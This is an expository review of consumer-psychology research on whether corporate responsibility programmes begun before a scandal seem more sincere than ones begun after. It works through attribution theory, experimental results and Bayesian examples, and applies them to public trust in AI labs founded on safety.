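# Responsibility Before or After a Scandal: How People Judge Corporate Sincerity, and What That Predicts for AI Labs Founded on Safety

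## What counts as acting early, and what the question about AI labs is

Corporate social responsibility (CSR) is what a company does for society or the environment beyond what law and ordinary business require. Since the 1990s, marketing and management researchers have studied what leads the public to give companies credit for CSR, including whether timing matters. The usual view is that people think better of CSR that a company begins unprompted than of the same work begun after a scandal. If that is right, it might also apply to companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), some of whose founders said from the start that they were acting out of concern for safety.

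Two invented paint manufacturers, Hadley and Corran, each announce that they will pay to test the drinking water of every household within five miles of their factories. They have equal budgets, use the same laboratory and issue nearly identical press releases. Hadley makes its announcement in a year when nobody has complained about anything, while Corran makes its announcement three weeks after a newspaper reported that solvent from its plant was in a village's wells. Do people who read about both programmes think the companies are equally sincere? If they believe Hadley more, what about acting early makes it seem more sincere?

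### The terms

Some researchers define CSR more broadly than others. Bhattacharya and Sen (2004) count everything a company does about its perceived obligations to society. Their paper, *Doing Better at Doing Good*, summarises their focus groups, surveys and experiments with consumers. It borrows a list of six CSR domains from a ratings database: product safety, community support, diversity, the treatment of employees, the environment and operations abroad. Under this definition, a company that makes its product safer than the law demands is engaged in CSR, even though no charity is involved. A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in how a company behaves, such as a customer, an employee, an investor, a regulator or the neighbour of a factory.

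CSR is proactive when a company begins it before any bad news about itself on that issue, and reactive when it begins after people have blamed the company for a harm or put it under pressure. Definitions in the literature differ in small but important ways. *Perceived Organizational Motives and Consumer Responses to Proactive and Reactive CSR* (Groza, Pronschinske and Walker, 2011) defines a programme as proactive if it starts before negative information reaches consumers. Taken literally, that would include a company that knows privately about a leak and starts testing wells before the newspapers find out. *Is reactive corporate social responsibility such a bad idea?* (Baghi and Antonetti, 2026) defines reactive CSR more narrowly, as an initiative that a company explicitly presents as making amends for a negative event.

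An attribution is the motive or cause that an observer assigns to an act. Most of this field's hypotheses come from attribution theory, the part of social psychology that studies how people explain behaviour. Groza and colleagues distinguish three kinds of motive. A company's motive is values-driven if it acts because it thinks the act is right, strategic-driven if it acts because doing so serves the business, and stakeholder-driven if it acts because customers and others demand it.

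Perceived sincerity is how far observers believe that the stated concern is a real reason for the act, even if it isn't the only one. One person whom Bhattacharya and Sen surveyed took the profit motive as proof of insincerity and dismissed corporate support for causes as a tax write-off. A member of one of their focus groups also noticed the profit motive, but was content for a company to gain from its good works and called the arrangement "a two-way street".

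### Four meanings of "early"

Researchers have used the single word "proactive" for at least four different situations. With Hadley as the example they are these:

- The initiative precedes any accusation. Hadley tests wells in a quiet year.
- The public statement precedes conduct that contradicts it. Hadley advertises its devotion to clean water, and a reporter later finds it dumping solvent.
- The company has a long record before a crisis. Hadley has paid for water testing for thirty years when one of its tanks bursts.
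- The founders started the company for the purpose. Hadley exists because two chemists wanted to make paint without solvents.

Most of the experiments concern an initiative that precedes an accusation, and even in these the date is seldom the only thing that changes. In *The Impact of Perceived Corporate Social Responsibility On Consumer Behavior*, Becker-Olsen and Hill (2005) called their variable "timing" and gave readers news about real companies. In the reactive versions, the retailer Home Depot worked with homeless shelters after it had laid off 1,200 people, 20 of whom became homeless, and Ford began a child-seat campaign after fourteen children had been severely injured in its vans. The proactive versions mentioned no layoffs or injured children, so readers who preferred the proactive company may have been responding to the absence of harm rather than to the date. The thoughts readers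 wrote down are consistent with this. Those who saw a reactive version wrote an average of 1.56 thoughts assigning blame, compared with 0.14 among those who saw a proactive one. Becker-Olsen and Hill concede that timing may be confounded with other factors, including who controlled the event.

People do not seem to dislike companies simply for reacting to an event. Becker-Olsen and Hill themselves cite earlier research in which consumers viewed donations after natural disasters more favorably than support for continuing causes. A company that donates after an earthquake acts late, but it did not cause the earthquake. In the comparison between Hadley and Corran, "early" may therefore mean little more than "not to blame".

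Speaking early works against a company when its later conduct contradicts what it said. Baghi and Antonetti, reviewing earlier experiments on corporate hypocrisy (the belief that a company claims to be something it is not), report that readers judged a company more hypocritical when its CSR came before its misconduct than when it came after. CSR that follows misconduct breaks no earlier promise. Groza and colleagues cite the same experiments as evidence that consumers prefer proactive CSR, although readers in them judged the company that spoke first more hypocritical. Proactive CSR is easy to confuse with a promise later broken because the good deed or statement comes first in both, and they differ only in what follows. An accusation against Corran doesn't discredit Hadley's programme, but if Hadley is found dumping solvent, its own advertisement becomes evidence against it.

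A separate question is whether a company's long record before a crisis softens people's judgement when something bad happens. Rim and Ferguson's results in *Proactive Versus Reactive CSR in a Crisis* suggest that proactive CSR can counter potential damage to a company's reputation. The University of Florida's plain-language summary of their work, *Does Your Company Have a Proactive Crisis Communications Plan?*, defines proactive CSR as what a company does voluntarily before a crisis. That definition covers both thirty years of water testing and a programme begun a month before the tank burst, though an observer might well distinguish between them.

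The same company can be early in one sense and late in another. Baghi and Antonetti open with Patagonia, an outdoor clothing brand known for its environmental activism. In 2023 journalists reported that it shared a Sri Lankan supplier with fast-fashion brands, and that people at the factory saw no difference between the brands' working conditions. Patagonia's founder, Yvon Chouinard, then committed the company to a daycare centre and a health and sanitation programme in the affected community. The daycare centre is reactive CSR by every definition above, but Patagonia had been known for decades for taking social responsibility seriously. Baghi and Antonetti suspected that this reputation would change how people judged the late response, and designed their experiments to test that.

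There is little direct evidence on how people judge companies founded for a social purpose. Bhattacharya and Sen report a consumer who said that it matters whether social responsibility belongs to a company's "founding principles" or is "a sort of add-on after the fact". The consumer meant after the company's founding, not after a scandal. But Bhattacharya and Sen use the remark to illustrate the view that consumers favour proactive companies over those that take up CSR defensively, to keep up with competitors, and they add that consumers named Tom's of Maine and Patagonia as pioneers. This treats founding purpose, being ahead of rivals and acting without pressure as one idea, though a company can have one without the others. A company can begin its good works long after its founding and still lead its industry, while a two-year-old company founded for a social purpose may have no record.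 Any company can also build a record over time, but it cannot acquire a founding purpose later.

### How researchers test it

The typical study is a short experiment on paper or on a screen. Groza and colleagues gave 115 undergraduates at an American university, who took part for course credit, a packet containing a news article about an invented firm, the Mayetta Food and Beverage Corporation. Each student was randomly assigned one of two versions. In the proactive version, Mayetta voluntarily gave money to remedy an environmental problem. In the reactive version, the initiative was part of its response to a problem it had caused. The students thought the study was about how best to spread corporate information, and they first answered some decoy questions about how the article was written.

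Students then rated statements such as "They are trying to give something back to the community" (a values-driven motive), "They feel their customers expect it" (stakeholder-driven) and "They hope to increase profits by supporting this initiative" (strategic-driven). They also rated the company from "dislike" to "like" on a seven-point scale and said how likely they were to buy from it. The researchers compared the average answers of each group. On the values-driven statements, students who read the proactive article averaged 4.78 and those who read the reactive article averaged 3.10. Because the articles were assigned at random, the difference between them is the best explanation for the difference in ratings, which is the method's main strength. The method cannot show which part of the article caused the difference, and here too the articles differed in both blame and date.

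Other studies vary this pattern. In the first of their two experiments, Becker-Olsen and Hill measured changes in opinion by having 108 adults in continuing education rate a well-known company before and after reading a newspaper clipping. The clipping placed an item about the company between two unrelated business stories. Participants also wrote down whatever had come to mind, and two coders sorted these thoughts into kinds. Baghi and Antonetti's first experiment, with 300 Italian participants, used an invented sportswear brand with a reputation for either sustainability or high performance. After a report of irresponsible behaviour, the brand either apologised or launched a programme. With the four resulting groups, the researchers could test whether the programme's effect depended on the brand's reputation. They also checked that readers had noticed the difference in reputation. On statements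 about caring for the environment, the sustainability brand scored 5.98 out of 7 and the performance brand 3.29.

Such an experiment measures how a few sentences affect people's stated opinion a few minutes later. Using an invented company keeps old likes and dislikes out of the answers, but Groza and colleagues acknowledge that it also prevents them from making claims about the world outside the experiment, and that students are a narrow sample. Becker-Olsen and Hill point out that consumers usually form opinions over a longer time than a study allows, and they call for research on actual buying. In any case, people do much less than they say they intend to. Bhattacharya and Sen quote a 2002 Cone Communications poll in which 84% of Americans said they would be likely to switch to a brand associated with a good cause if price and quality were similar. They warn that such figures are misleading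 about how customers really respond, since price and quality are rarely similar.

Experimenters tell participants about a company's good works, but Bhattacharya and Sen found that, outside the laboratory, large groups of consumers had no idea what companies were doing for society. A company can gain from having acted early only with people who know that it did, and this qualifies everything said here about reputation.

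### The question about AI labs

An AI lab here is a company that develops AI models. A safety-founded lab is one whose founders gave safety (preventing serious harm from AI) as a reason for starting it. Anthropic and OpenAI are the obvious candidates, unlike companies such as Meta and Microsoft, which were in other businesses before they took up AI.

The question is whether the same people would believe the same safety claim more readily from a safety-founded lab than from another developer. The claim might be that the company will hold back a new model until outside testers have examined it. The same question applies to ambiguous events. If a lab postpones a release without giving details, an observer may attribute the delay to caution, technical trouble or a manoeuvre against a competitor. Benefit of the doubt means interpreting the same claim or ambiguous event more favourably than if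 it came from another company.

The question is about labs that are the same except for their origins, but real labs also differ in size, age, ownership and fame. Some of these differences affect how people judge a company's motives. Bhattacharya and Sen found that people were more willing to credit good motives to a small, private firm than to a big, impersonal one. If people trusted a young lab founded on safety more than an old conglomerate, the founding might have nothing to do with it. The cleanest test would follow the design of Groza and colleagues. Everyone would read the same article with the same safety claim, but half of the copies would include a sentence about why the founders started the company.

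Even then the answer might not favour the safety-founded lab. Founders who publicize their mission make a public statement before the company has done anything else. Hadley's chemists said publicly that they were against solvents, which gave later reporters a standard to measure them by. Acting early may therefore earn a safety-founded lab credit, but it also exposes the lab to a charge of hypocrisy, and the lab may be too young to have the long record that could protect it.

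The question here is whether people believe a lab, not whether the lab deserves to be believed. Observers can misjudge a company's sincerity in either direction, and the experiments cannot show whether they judge motives correctly. The Mayetta Food and Beverage Corporation, for example, is fictional, so it had no motives for the students to get right or wrong. If people trusted safety-founded labs more, that would not be evidence that these labs are more careful, and distrust would not show that their founders were insincere. Evidence on that would have to come from what the labs do when keeping a safety promise costs them money or slows them down.

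## How people infer a company's motives

Outsiders can't see why Hadley or Corran decided to test wells, so readers of the two announcements have to infer each company's reasons from the act and its circumstances. Attribution theory began as an account of how people infer the reasons for one another's behaviour.

### From an act to a motive

Edward Jones and Keith Davis proposed the theory of correspondent inference in 1965. An inference is "correspondent" when the same description fits both the act and the person, as when someone does a generous thing and observers conclude that he is generous. Jones and Harris (1967) worked from this theory and began with the commonsense idea that people assume a statement reflects the speaker's attitude when the speaker seems to have made it freely.

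Jones and Davis proposed that an observer first asks whether the actor knew what the act would bring about and was able to do it. If a clerk at Hadley had ordered the water tests by mistake, nobody would call the company caring. If the act seems intentional, the observer then compares it with what the actor could have done instead and ignores any consequences the options share. Suppose Hadley could have spent the same money on sponsoring a football stadium. Either choice would have put its name in the newspaper and pleased the mayor, so neither consequence explains why it chose the tests. Only the tests tell households what is in their water. Jones and Davis called such a difference a noncommon effect, and the fewer of them there are, the clearer the motive. Corran's motive is less clear because its tests have several such effects. They inform the villagers, but they also calm an angry public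 and give the company's lawyers something to show a judge.

Observers also consider whether almost anyone would have done the same. JoVE, a publisher of science-education videos, gives the example of openly disagreeing with a group, which reveals more about a person than going along with it. Corporate good works reveal less about a company because everyone approves of them. *The Effect of Corporate Social Responsibility Activities on Companies With Bad Reputations* (Yoon, Gürhan-Canli and Schwarz, 2006) reviews research showing that good behaviour is weaker evidence of character than bad behaviour. Social pressure encourages good behaviour, and even bad people sometimes do good things. Bad behaviour goes against that pressure, so observers attribute it to the person.

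Harold Kelley, another social psychologist, later added two principles. Under the discounting principle, an observer gives less weight to one possible cause of an act when another plausible cause is present. The newspaper report is reason enough for Corran to test the wells, so readers have less reason to infer that Corran cares about the villagers. They can't tell whether it does, because a caring company and an indifferent one would probably both have ordered the tests. Under the augmentation principle, an observer gives more weight to a motive that overcame an obstacle, such as cost, risk or opposition. If the tests might expose Hadley to lawsuits over its own old leaks, readers have more reason to think that its managers wanted the villagers to know.

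Yoon and colleagues describe the correspondence bias, a well-documented tendency to take behaviour at face value even when the situation is obvious and sufficient to explain it. A company may therefore get more credit by default than its circumstances justify. But Yoon and colleagues also cite experiments by Steven Fein, James Hilton and others in which people who suspected an ulterior motive weighed several explanations at once instead of taking the act at face value. These people were still willing to credit a good motive if they learned something that made the ulterior one unlikely.

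### Recognising a sales tactic

People have an ongoing reason to be suspicious of companies, because most of what companies say to the public is meant to sell something. In Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's persuasion knowledge model (1994), consumers learn over the years how advertisers and salespeople work, and they use that knowledge to cope with each new attempt to persuade them. Recognising a tactic can change how they interpret an act. A shopper may enjoy a sales assistant's compliment until she remembers that the assistant works on commission.

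In Becker-Olsen and Hill's first experiment, adults read that a well-liked company, Home Depot or Revlon, had begun a social programme. Some read that the company hoped to help people at risk, and others that it hoped to boost sales. When the programme suited the company's business and had a social goal, readers wrote down an average of 1.37 thoughts, mostly general praise such as "Home Depot is a good firm". When the goal was sales, they wrote an average of 2.48, and these were more specific. One reader doubted that the programme would help homeless people, while another thought it was a good project for Revlon. Readers who noticed the profit motive thought harder about the programme, though not all of them thought worse of it.

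### Which motives people accept

Pam Ellen, Deborah Webb and Lois Mohr (2006) sorted the motives that consumers attribute to companies into four kinds. Three are the values-driven, strategic and stakeholder-driven motives that Groza and colleagues later used. The fourth is egoistic, meaning that consumers think the company is exploiting the cause instead of helping it. A grocer that supports a food bank partly to win customers has a strategic motive, while one that uses the food bank's name to sell groceries and gives it almost nothing has an egoistic motive. Ellen, Webb and Mohr found that consumers responded well to programmes they considered values-driven or strategic, and badly to those they considered stakeholder-driven or egoistic.

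So people can accept that a company profits from its good works. Groza and colleagues explain that consumers regard attracting and keeping customers as a normal aim of business, whereas good works done only under pressure seem forced and insincere. Their data fit this explanation. In the Mayetta experiment, each extra point a student gave to values-driven motives was associated with liking the company 0.87 points more, each extra point for strategic motives with 0.19 points more, and each extra point for stakeholder motives with 0.20 points less. Answers about buying from the company followed the same pattern. These are only associations, because the researchers randomly assigned the articles but not the students' beliefs about motives. A student who already liked Mayetta might have rated its motives more kindly.

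A simple version of discounting doesn't easily explain why people accept strategic motives. It predicts that if profit is reason enough to support a food bank, people who see the profit will doubt the company's kindness. Yoon and colleagues' experiments help explain why they often don't.

### Companies with bad reputations

Yoon and colleagues gave 128 undergraduates a short description of Zenet, an invented Belgian cigarette manufacturer. One group rated the company on that description alone. The others also read that Zenet supported either cancer charities or environmental ones. This information came from either the company's advertising or an independent organisation that rates corporate conduct. A second experiment, with 124 students, used the real oil company Exxon and a newspaper article as the neutral source. The materials described Exxon as the worst in its industry at taking environmental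 responsibility seriously, but the researchers told the students afterwards that this was incorrect.

The table gives each company's average rating on a scale from 1 to 7. The "close" cause is the one related to harm from the company's own business (cancer for Zenet, the environment for Exxon), and the "distant" cause is the other one.

| Company | No good works mentioned | Close cause, company's advertising | Close cause, neutral source | Distant cause, company's advertising | Distant cause, neutral source |
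|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenet | 3.27 | 2.31 | 3.45 | 3.46 | 4.38 |
| Exxon | 3.24 | 2.03 | 3.12 | 3.61 | 5.13 |

When a company advertised its support for a close cause, students thought worse of it than if they had heard nothing about its good works. Their opinion clearly improved only when a neutral source reported the company's support for a distant cause. Students doubted the company's motive rather than the truth of the advertisements, since they found the information about equally credible from either source.

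In every version of both experiments, students were nearly certain that the company wanted to improve its image, with average ratings of about 6.5 out of 7, so that belief can't explain why some versions worked and others backfired. Ratings of sincerity did vary. In the Zenet experiment, they averaged 2.22 when students learned of the donations from the company's advertising and 3.27 when they learned of them from the independent organisation. Yoon and colleagues conclude that people take the image motive for granted and then ask how serious the company is about the cause.

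Their third experiment, with 139 students, used a direct clue to a company's seriousness, which was how much it gave compared with what it spent advertising the gift. A cigarette manufacturer and a maker of nicotine patches each advertised their support for cancer charities. Some students read that the company had given $18.3 million and spent $2.1 million on advertising the gift, others read the same figures reversed, and others read nothing about donations. The cigarette manufacturer scored 4.17 when it gave more than it spent on advertising, 3.27 when students read nothing about donations, and 1.63 when it spent more on advertising. The maker of nicotine patches, which people already liked, scored 6.30, 5.65 and 4.21. A company with a good reputation could therefore lower its score by giving $2.1 million if it spent far more on publicity. Yoon and colleagues deliberately made the contrasts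 stark and acknowledge that real cases are seldom so clear. They also point out that a company that spends little on publicity may leave many consumers unaware of its gift.

The penalty for supporting a close cause seems to depend on reputation. Becker-Olsen and Hill found the opposite with their well-liked companies, where a programme that suited the company's business raised opinion of the company by an average of 0.38 points and one that didn't lowered it by 0.79. *What's in it for you* (Radema, 2021) varied both an invented clothing company's reputation and how closely the cause was related to its business. The 225 participants attributed the fewest self-serving motives to a company with a good reputation and a closely related cause, and the most to a company with a bad reputation and a closely related cause. The support is modest, because this is a master's thesis that recruited participants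 through social media, but it would explain the conflict. People see a related cause as something a company they trust knows how to help with, but as a cover for the harm if they don't trust the company.

### Admitting that the company will gain

Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier (2003) tested whether a company that expects to profit from its good works does better to say so or keep quiet. *Coming Clean* (Coppock, 2003) described the experiment for a magazine on non-profit management. Forehand and Grier had 160 students read about unnamed companies selling baby food, software, sports clothing or health insurance. The software company, for example, paid its employees to tutor people in computer skills. In one version, the company said only that it hoped to help with a major social problem. In another, it also admitted that it hoped to expand the market for its software. The students then explained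 why they thought the company had started the programme and rated the company's trustworthiness, sincerity and other qualities.

When the benefit to the company was easy to see, companies that didn't mention it scored lower, and admitting it did no apparent harm. Forehand and Grier concluded that people object less to the profit than to the gap between the motive a company states and the one they can see. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Perception of Deception* quotes Grier as saying that "it's the perception of deception" that makes consumers sceptical. Students felt deceived only when they read about the charitable goal without the commercial one. An earlier version of the study, *When Is Honesty The Best Policy* (Grier and Forehand, 2002), distinguishes momentary distrust of one actor's motives from a lasting tendency to distrust people in general. A company can avoid provoking the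 momentary distrust but can do little about the lasting kind.

Among students who hadn't noticed any self-interest on their own, however, companies that admitted a profit motive did worse than companies that kept quiet. Discounting predicts this, because the admission gave these students another reason for the programme that they would not otherwise have considered. The advice to be candid therefore applies to companies whose audience already suspects them.

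Becker-Olsen and Hill's results are less favourable to candour. Readers' opinion of a company fell by 0.34 points when its programme aimed at sales and rose by 0.21 when it aimed at helping people. Even so, the commercial goal did not significantly lower ratings of the company's credibility, and a commercial programme still improved opinion slightly if it suited the company's business. The results may differ from Forehand and Grier's because of the wording. Forehand and Grier's candid companies stated both a charitable and a commercial goal, while Becker-Olsen and Hill's stated only the commercial one, which gave readers little reason to credit the company with any other motive.

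George Newman and Daylian Cain (2014) found a harsher reaction, which they called tainted altruism. In one experiment, participants read about a man who volunteered at a woman's workplace to win her affection. Some read that she worked at a homeless shelter and others that she worked at a coffee shop. His motive was equally selfish in both versions, but participants judged him less moral when he also helped the homeless. Newman and Cain found similar reactions to companies that profited from charity.

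Discounting can't explain this. If people only denied the man credit for kindness, they should rate him level with the man at the coffee shop, and the benefit to the shelter should put him ahead. Newman and Cain's explanation is that people compare the two men with different alternatives. They judge someone who does good for selfish reasons against a person who does the same good unselfishly, but they don't think of the man at the coffee shop as a failed altruist. Participants judged the person or company more kindly when reminded that it need not have done any good at all. People may therefore believe a company's account of its mixed motives and still hold those motives against it. Forehand and Grier's remedy works by closing the gap between stated and visible motives, so it wouldn't necessarily help.

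### Discounting in numbers

Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows how much discounting is reasonable. A claim should raise an observer's belief that a company is sincere only as far as a sincere company is likelier to make that claim than an insincere one. If both are equally likely to make it, the claim should change nothing, however warmly the company words it. In odds form:

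odds of sincerity after the claim = odds before × (chance that a sincere company makes the claim ÷ chance that an insincere company makes it)

In the earlier example, an AI lab promises to hold back a new model until outside testers have examined it. An observer who knows nothing else about the lab starts at 50%. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Circumstances of the claim | Sincere labs that would make it | Insincere labs that would make it | Ratio | Belief in sincerity afterwards |
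|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has asked for it | 40% | 10% | 4 | 80% |
| After an accident, with regulators and reporters demanding it | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 55% |
| Nobody has asked for it, but business customers pay more for tested models | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 60% |

In a hypothetical group of 200 such labs, 100 are sincere. If nobody has asked for the claim, 40 sincere labs and 10 insincere ones make it, so 40 of the 50 labs making it are sincere. Under pressure, 90 sincere labs and 75 insincere ones make it, so only 90 of the 165 are sincere, and an observer learns very little from the claim. Even without a scandal, an early, voluntary promise can be weak evidence of sincerity if it is good for business, because insincere labs also have a reason to make it.

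When a company is under pressure to make a promise, observers can learn more from its silence than from a promise. After the accident, 10 of the sincere labs and 25 of the insincere ones still say nothing, so the chance that a silent lab is sincere is about 29%. It would be 40% if nobody had asked for a promise. A company responding to a scandal may therefore gain little by promising to do better but lose a good deal by refusing to.

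The starting belief matters too. An observer who is 80% confident that the lab is sincere, perhaps because of what she knows about its past, moves only to 83% after the promise made under pressure. One who begins at 20% moves to 23%. Both have updated correctly on the same promise, but they disagree about the lab almost as much as before. An observer may give a lab the benefit of the doubt because she began with more confidence in it, or because she thinks an insincere lab of this kind would be unlikely to make such a claim.

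Belief in the company's sincerity rises in all three rows of the table. Discounting only makes it rise less, so discounting alone can't produce the backfire that Yoon and colleagues found. A careful observer will think worse of a company's motives after a good deed only if the deed as a whole is something insincere companies do more often than sincere ones. Spending $18.3 million to advertise a $2.1 million gift could well be such a deed. If 5% of sincere companies and 30% of insincere ones would do it, belief falls from 50% to 14%. Concealing a commercial motive could have the same effect, if honest companies usually admit to such motives.

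Augmentation corresponds to a high ratio. Suppose the AI lab will lose a large contract if it waits for the testers, and that 30% of sincere labs would wait anyway but only 3% of insincere ones would. If the lab waits, the observer's belief that it is sincere should rise from 50% to 91%. That is a larger increase than the unprompted promise produced, even though fewer sincere labs would wait than would make the promise.

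## Programmes launched before or after a scandal: the experiments and the sales data

Discounting is a reason to expect people to credit Hadley more than Corran for the same water tests, but it doesn't predict how much more. In each of several experiments that measured the difference, people thought better of the company whose programme came before any trouble, by a margin that ranged from moderate to very large. Much of that margin is probably due to the trouble itself, which the proactive companies never had.

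### How large the difference is

Becker-Olsen and Hill tested timing on 150 people from an adult education programme, with an average age of 36. They chose three companies that people in a pretest had liked equally, and gave each a cause close to its business. Home Depot and Ford appeared in the stories about layoffs and child seats, and the third company was Toys R Us. In the reactive version of its story, Toys R Us started programmes for missing children after someone abducted a seven-year-old girl from one of its stores and murdered her. In the proactive version, it started them without any such event.

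Opinion of the companies rose among people who read a proactive version and fell among those who read a reactive one. Readers of the proactive versions were also more willing to buy from the companies and rated them as more credible. The credibility rating combined trust in the company with beliefs about its values and its care for customers.

Students in Groza and colleagues' experiments had a much stronger preference for voluntary action. In the first experiment, those who read that the Mayetta Food and Beverage Corporation had acted voluntarily liked it 2.27 points more, on a seven-point scale, than those who read that it was responding to a problem it had caused. They were also 1.99 points more willing to buy its products. A second experiment, with 271 other students, produced differences of 2.64 and 1.94 points.

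*Consumer Response to Proactive and Reactive Corporate Social Responsibility (CSR) Contributions* (Siddique, 2022), a master's thesis at Brock University, used older participants. Siddique recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and dropped those who failed attention checks. In the first experiment, 185 people read about Runner, an invented maker of sports shoes. In the second, 171 people read about an invented furniture company. The reactive groups read about a harm the company had caused before reading about its good works, and they rated the company lower on every measure in both experiments.

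The questions differed between these studies, so the results are easier to compare after dividing each difference by the standard deviation, roughly how far individual answers typically fall from their group's average. Psychologists call the result Cohen's d and usually count 0.8 as large. The figures below are calculated from the averages and test statistics in each study. Those for the 150 adults and for Siddique's participants assume that the proactive and reactive groups were the same size.

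| Participants | Company | Opinion of the company (d) | Willingness to buy (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 adult students | Home Depot, Ford or Toys R Us | 0.9 (credibility only) | 0.6 |
| 115 undergraduates | Mayetta (invented) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 271 undergraduates | Mayetta (invented) | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 185 online participants | Runner (invented) | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 171 online participants | Furniture company (invented) | 0.9 | 0.7 |

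If answers follow a bell curve, a value of 2.0 means the average reader of the proactive article was more willing to buy than about 98% of readers of the reactive one. At 0.6, the figure is about 73%.

### Students and invented companies

The differences among undergraduates are two or three times as large as those among the other participants. Part of the reason may be that undergraduates at one university resemble each other, so their answers vary less, and dividing by a smaller standard deviation gives a larger d. Groza and colleagues chose such a uniform group partly because it makes the two versions of an article easier to compare. But the undergraduates' preference was also larger in points on the scale. Siddique's participants preferred the proactive company by 1.50 points in the first experiment and 0.89 in the second.

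It probably also matters that the company was invented. The students knew only what the article said about Mayetta, so one report of environmental damage was a large share of what they knew. People in the pretest for Becker-Olsen and Hill's experiment had rated Ford, Home Depot and Toys R Us above 6 out of 7 for likeability. Someone who has shopped happily at Home Depot for years has more to judge it by than one article. This can't be the whole explanation, since Siddique's companies were also invented and the differences there were smaller than for Mayetta.

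Adults of several ages shared the students' preference for proactive companies, so it isn't limited to students, though its size is much less certain. For real organisations that people have heard of, including the better-known AI labs, the adults' reactions to Ford and Home Depot are a better guide than the students' reactions to Mayetta.

### What readers thought the motives were

Groza and colleagues asked students about values-driven, strategic-driven and stakeholder-driven motives in both of their experiments. Siddique asked the same questions in the furniture experiment and added a set on egoistic motives. The next table gives the difference between the proactive and reactive groups, again in standard deviations. A positive number means readers saw more of that motive in the proactive company.

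| Motive | Mayetta, 115 students | Mayetta, 271 students | Furniture company, 171 adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values-driven | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Strategic-driven | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Stakeholder-driven | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| Egoistic | not asked | not asked | −0.8 |

Readers thought the proactive company cared more and was also more motivated by business. Groza and colleagues had expected both results, because a programme that nobody demanded takes planning. Readers evidently did not assume that a stronger profit motive meant less kindness, as a simple version of discounting would predict.

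The stakeholder-driven ratings are more surprising. Readers of the reactive articles saw only slightly more outside pressure than other readers did in the Mayetta experiments, and slightly less in the furniture experiment. The difference should have been much larger if people distrust late programmes because outsiders forced the company to act. In Groza and colleagues' first experiment, it was small enough to be due to chance. It was the same size in the second, but statistically significant because more than twice as many students took part. The averages in all three experiments lay between 4.3 and 5.5 out of 7, so people may assume that customers expect good works of every company, whether or not it has had a scandal.

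Reactive companies therefore lost the most on whether people believed they cared. The furniture company also seemed more selfish when it acted late, averaging 5.37 on egoistic motives compared with 4.54 when it acted early. Becker-Olsen and Hill's participants wrote about motives roughly as often in both versions, but they described the proactive companies as helping in a way that benefited both the company and the cause, and the reactive ones as selfish and driven by profit.

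Groza and colleagues then tested whether beliefs about motives explain why students preferred the proactive company. They compared the difference between the two groups before and after statistically controlling for how values-driven and strategic each student thought Mayetta was. In the first experiment, the difference in liking shrank from 2.27 points to 1.12, and the difference in willingness to buy shrank from 1.99 to 1.42. In the second, they shrank from 2.64 to 1.74 and from 1.94 to 1.14. Statisticians call this partial mediation. Beliefs about motives account for about 30% to 50% of the preference, on the generous assumption that the beliefs shaped the liking and not the other way round. The rest must have another cause, and the obvious candidate is disapproval of a company that damages the environment.

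The second Mayetta experiment also varied the article's apparent source. Half the students read it as a page from the company's website and half as a page from the website of *The New York Times*, which they considered far more credible (6.08 out of 7, compared with 3.86). Groza and colleagues report that the company's website widened the difference between proactive and reactive programmes. Most of the widening came from the reactive programme, for which students rated Mayetta's motives as values-driven at 2.64 on the company's website and 3.15 in the newspaper. For the proactive programme, the ratings were 5.26 and 5.12, a difference well within chance.

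Groza and colleagues advise companies to publicise proactive programmes themselves and leave the reporting of reactive ones to others. Their results mainly support the advice about reactive programmes, and only tentatively, because the source of the news had an effect when they analysed each motive separately but not when they analysed all three together. They also varied whether the programme took place in the students' home state or in Malaysia. Students found the local programme more relevant to themselves but didn't judge its motives differently.

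### Blame or timing

The main weakness of all these experiments is that the reactive company has done something wrong and the proactive company hasn't. Suppose the public rates paint manufacturers from 0 to 100, and that Hadley and Corran both start at 60. These numbers are invented:

| | Company announces no water tests | Company announces water tests |
|---|---|---|
| No harm reported | 60 | 65 (Hadley) |
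| Solvent found in wells | 25 | 40 (Corran) |

The tests raised Hadley's rating by 5 points and Corran's by 15, so Corran's late programme did more for its reputation than Hadley's early one. Corran still rates 25 points lower because of the solvent, and a researcher who compared only the two companies would mistake that gap for an advantage of acting early. The Mayetta experiments and Siddique's collected only the ratings in the right-hand column. Becker-Olsen and Hill also asked people for their opinion before they read anything, which approximates the top left cell. None of these researchers had a group who read about the harm but no programme, so they can't tell whether a reactive programme helped or hurt.

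The best evidence that blame explains much of the difference between reactions to reactive and proactive programmes comes from Becker-Olsen and Hill, who conclude that people who blame a company strongly question its motives and judge its actions harshly. Their participants wrote an average of 4.56 thoughts after a reactive version and 2.36 after a proactive one, and thoughts that blamed the company made up 1.42 of the 2.20 extra. Participants also rated the reactive companies as less capable, but only on questions about management. They rated the products no differently. Becker-Olsen and Hill suggest that readers thought the managers could have prevented what happened. The injuries to fourteen children might be evidence about whether Ford's managers are competent, but the date of its child-seat campaign is not.

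Siddique's results on the type of cause raise the same difficulty. Siddique argued that people put more weight on environmental problems than on social ones, so timing should matter more for environmental programmes. Participants rated how responsible they considered Runner. The difference between the proactive and reactive versions was 1.99 points when the programme consisted of recycled materials and tree planting, and 1.32 when it consisted of safer shoes and money to fight obesity. For the furniture company it was 1.40 points for environmental programmes and 0.68 for social ones. But the harm changed along with the programme. In the environmental version the furniture company had polluted, and in the social version it had used unethical suppliers. If readers considered pollution the worse offence, the result would be the same even if nobody cared about timing. Siddique asked 50 other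 people to rate how serious the two offences were and found no significant difference, but with so few raters a difference of a full point could have gone undetected.

To test whether acting early makes a company seem more sincere, a researcher has to hold the harm constant and vary whether the programme comes before or after it. Wagner, Lutz and Weitz did something close to this in their experiments on hypocrisy, in which good works followed by misconduct damaged a company's image. Separating timing from blame is unnecessary if the question is only how the public regards a company in trouble, since reactive CSR by definition follows blame.

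The distinction matters for AI labs. Suppose one lab was founded on safety and another began its safety research long after its founding, with no accident to answer for. Neither resembles Corran. The experiments suggest that people would trust either lab more than one that began safety research after its model had hurt someone, but not that they would trust the safety-founded lab more than the other. The large values of d in the first table don't apply to the comparison between these two labs.

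### Whether a late programme helps

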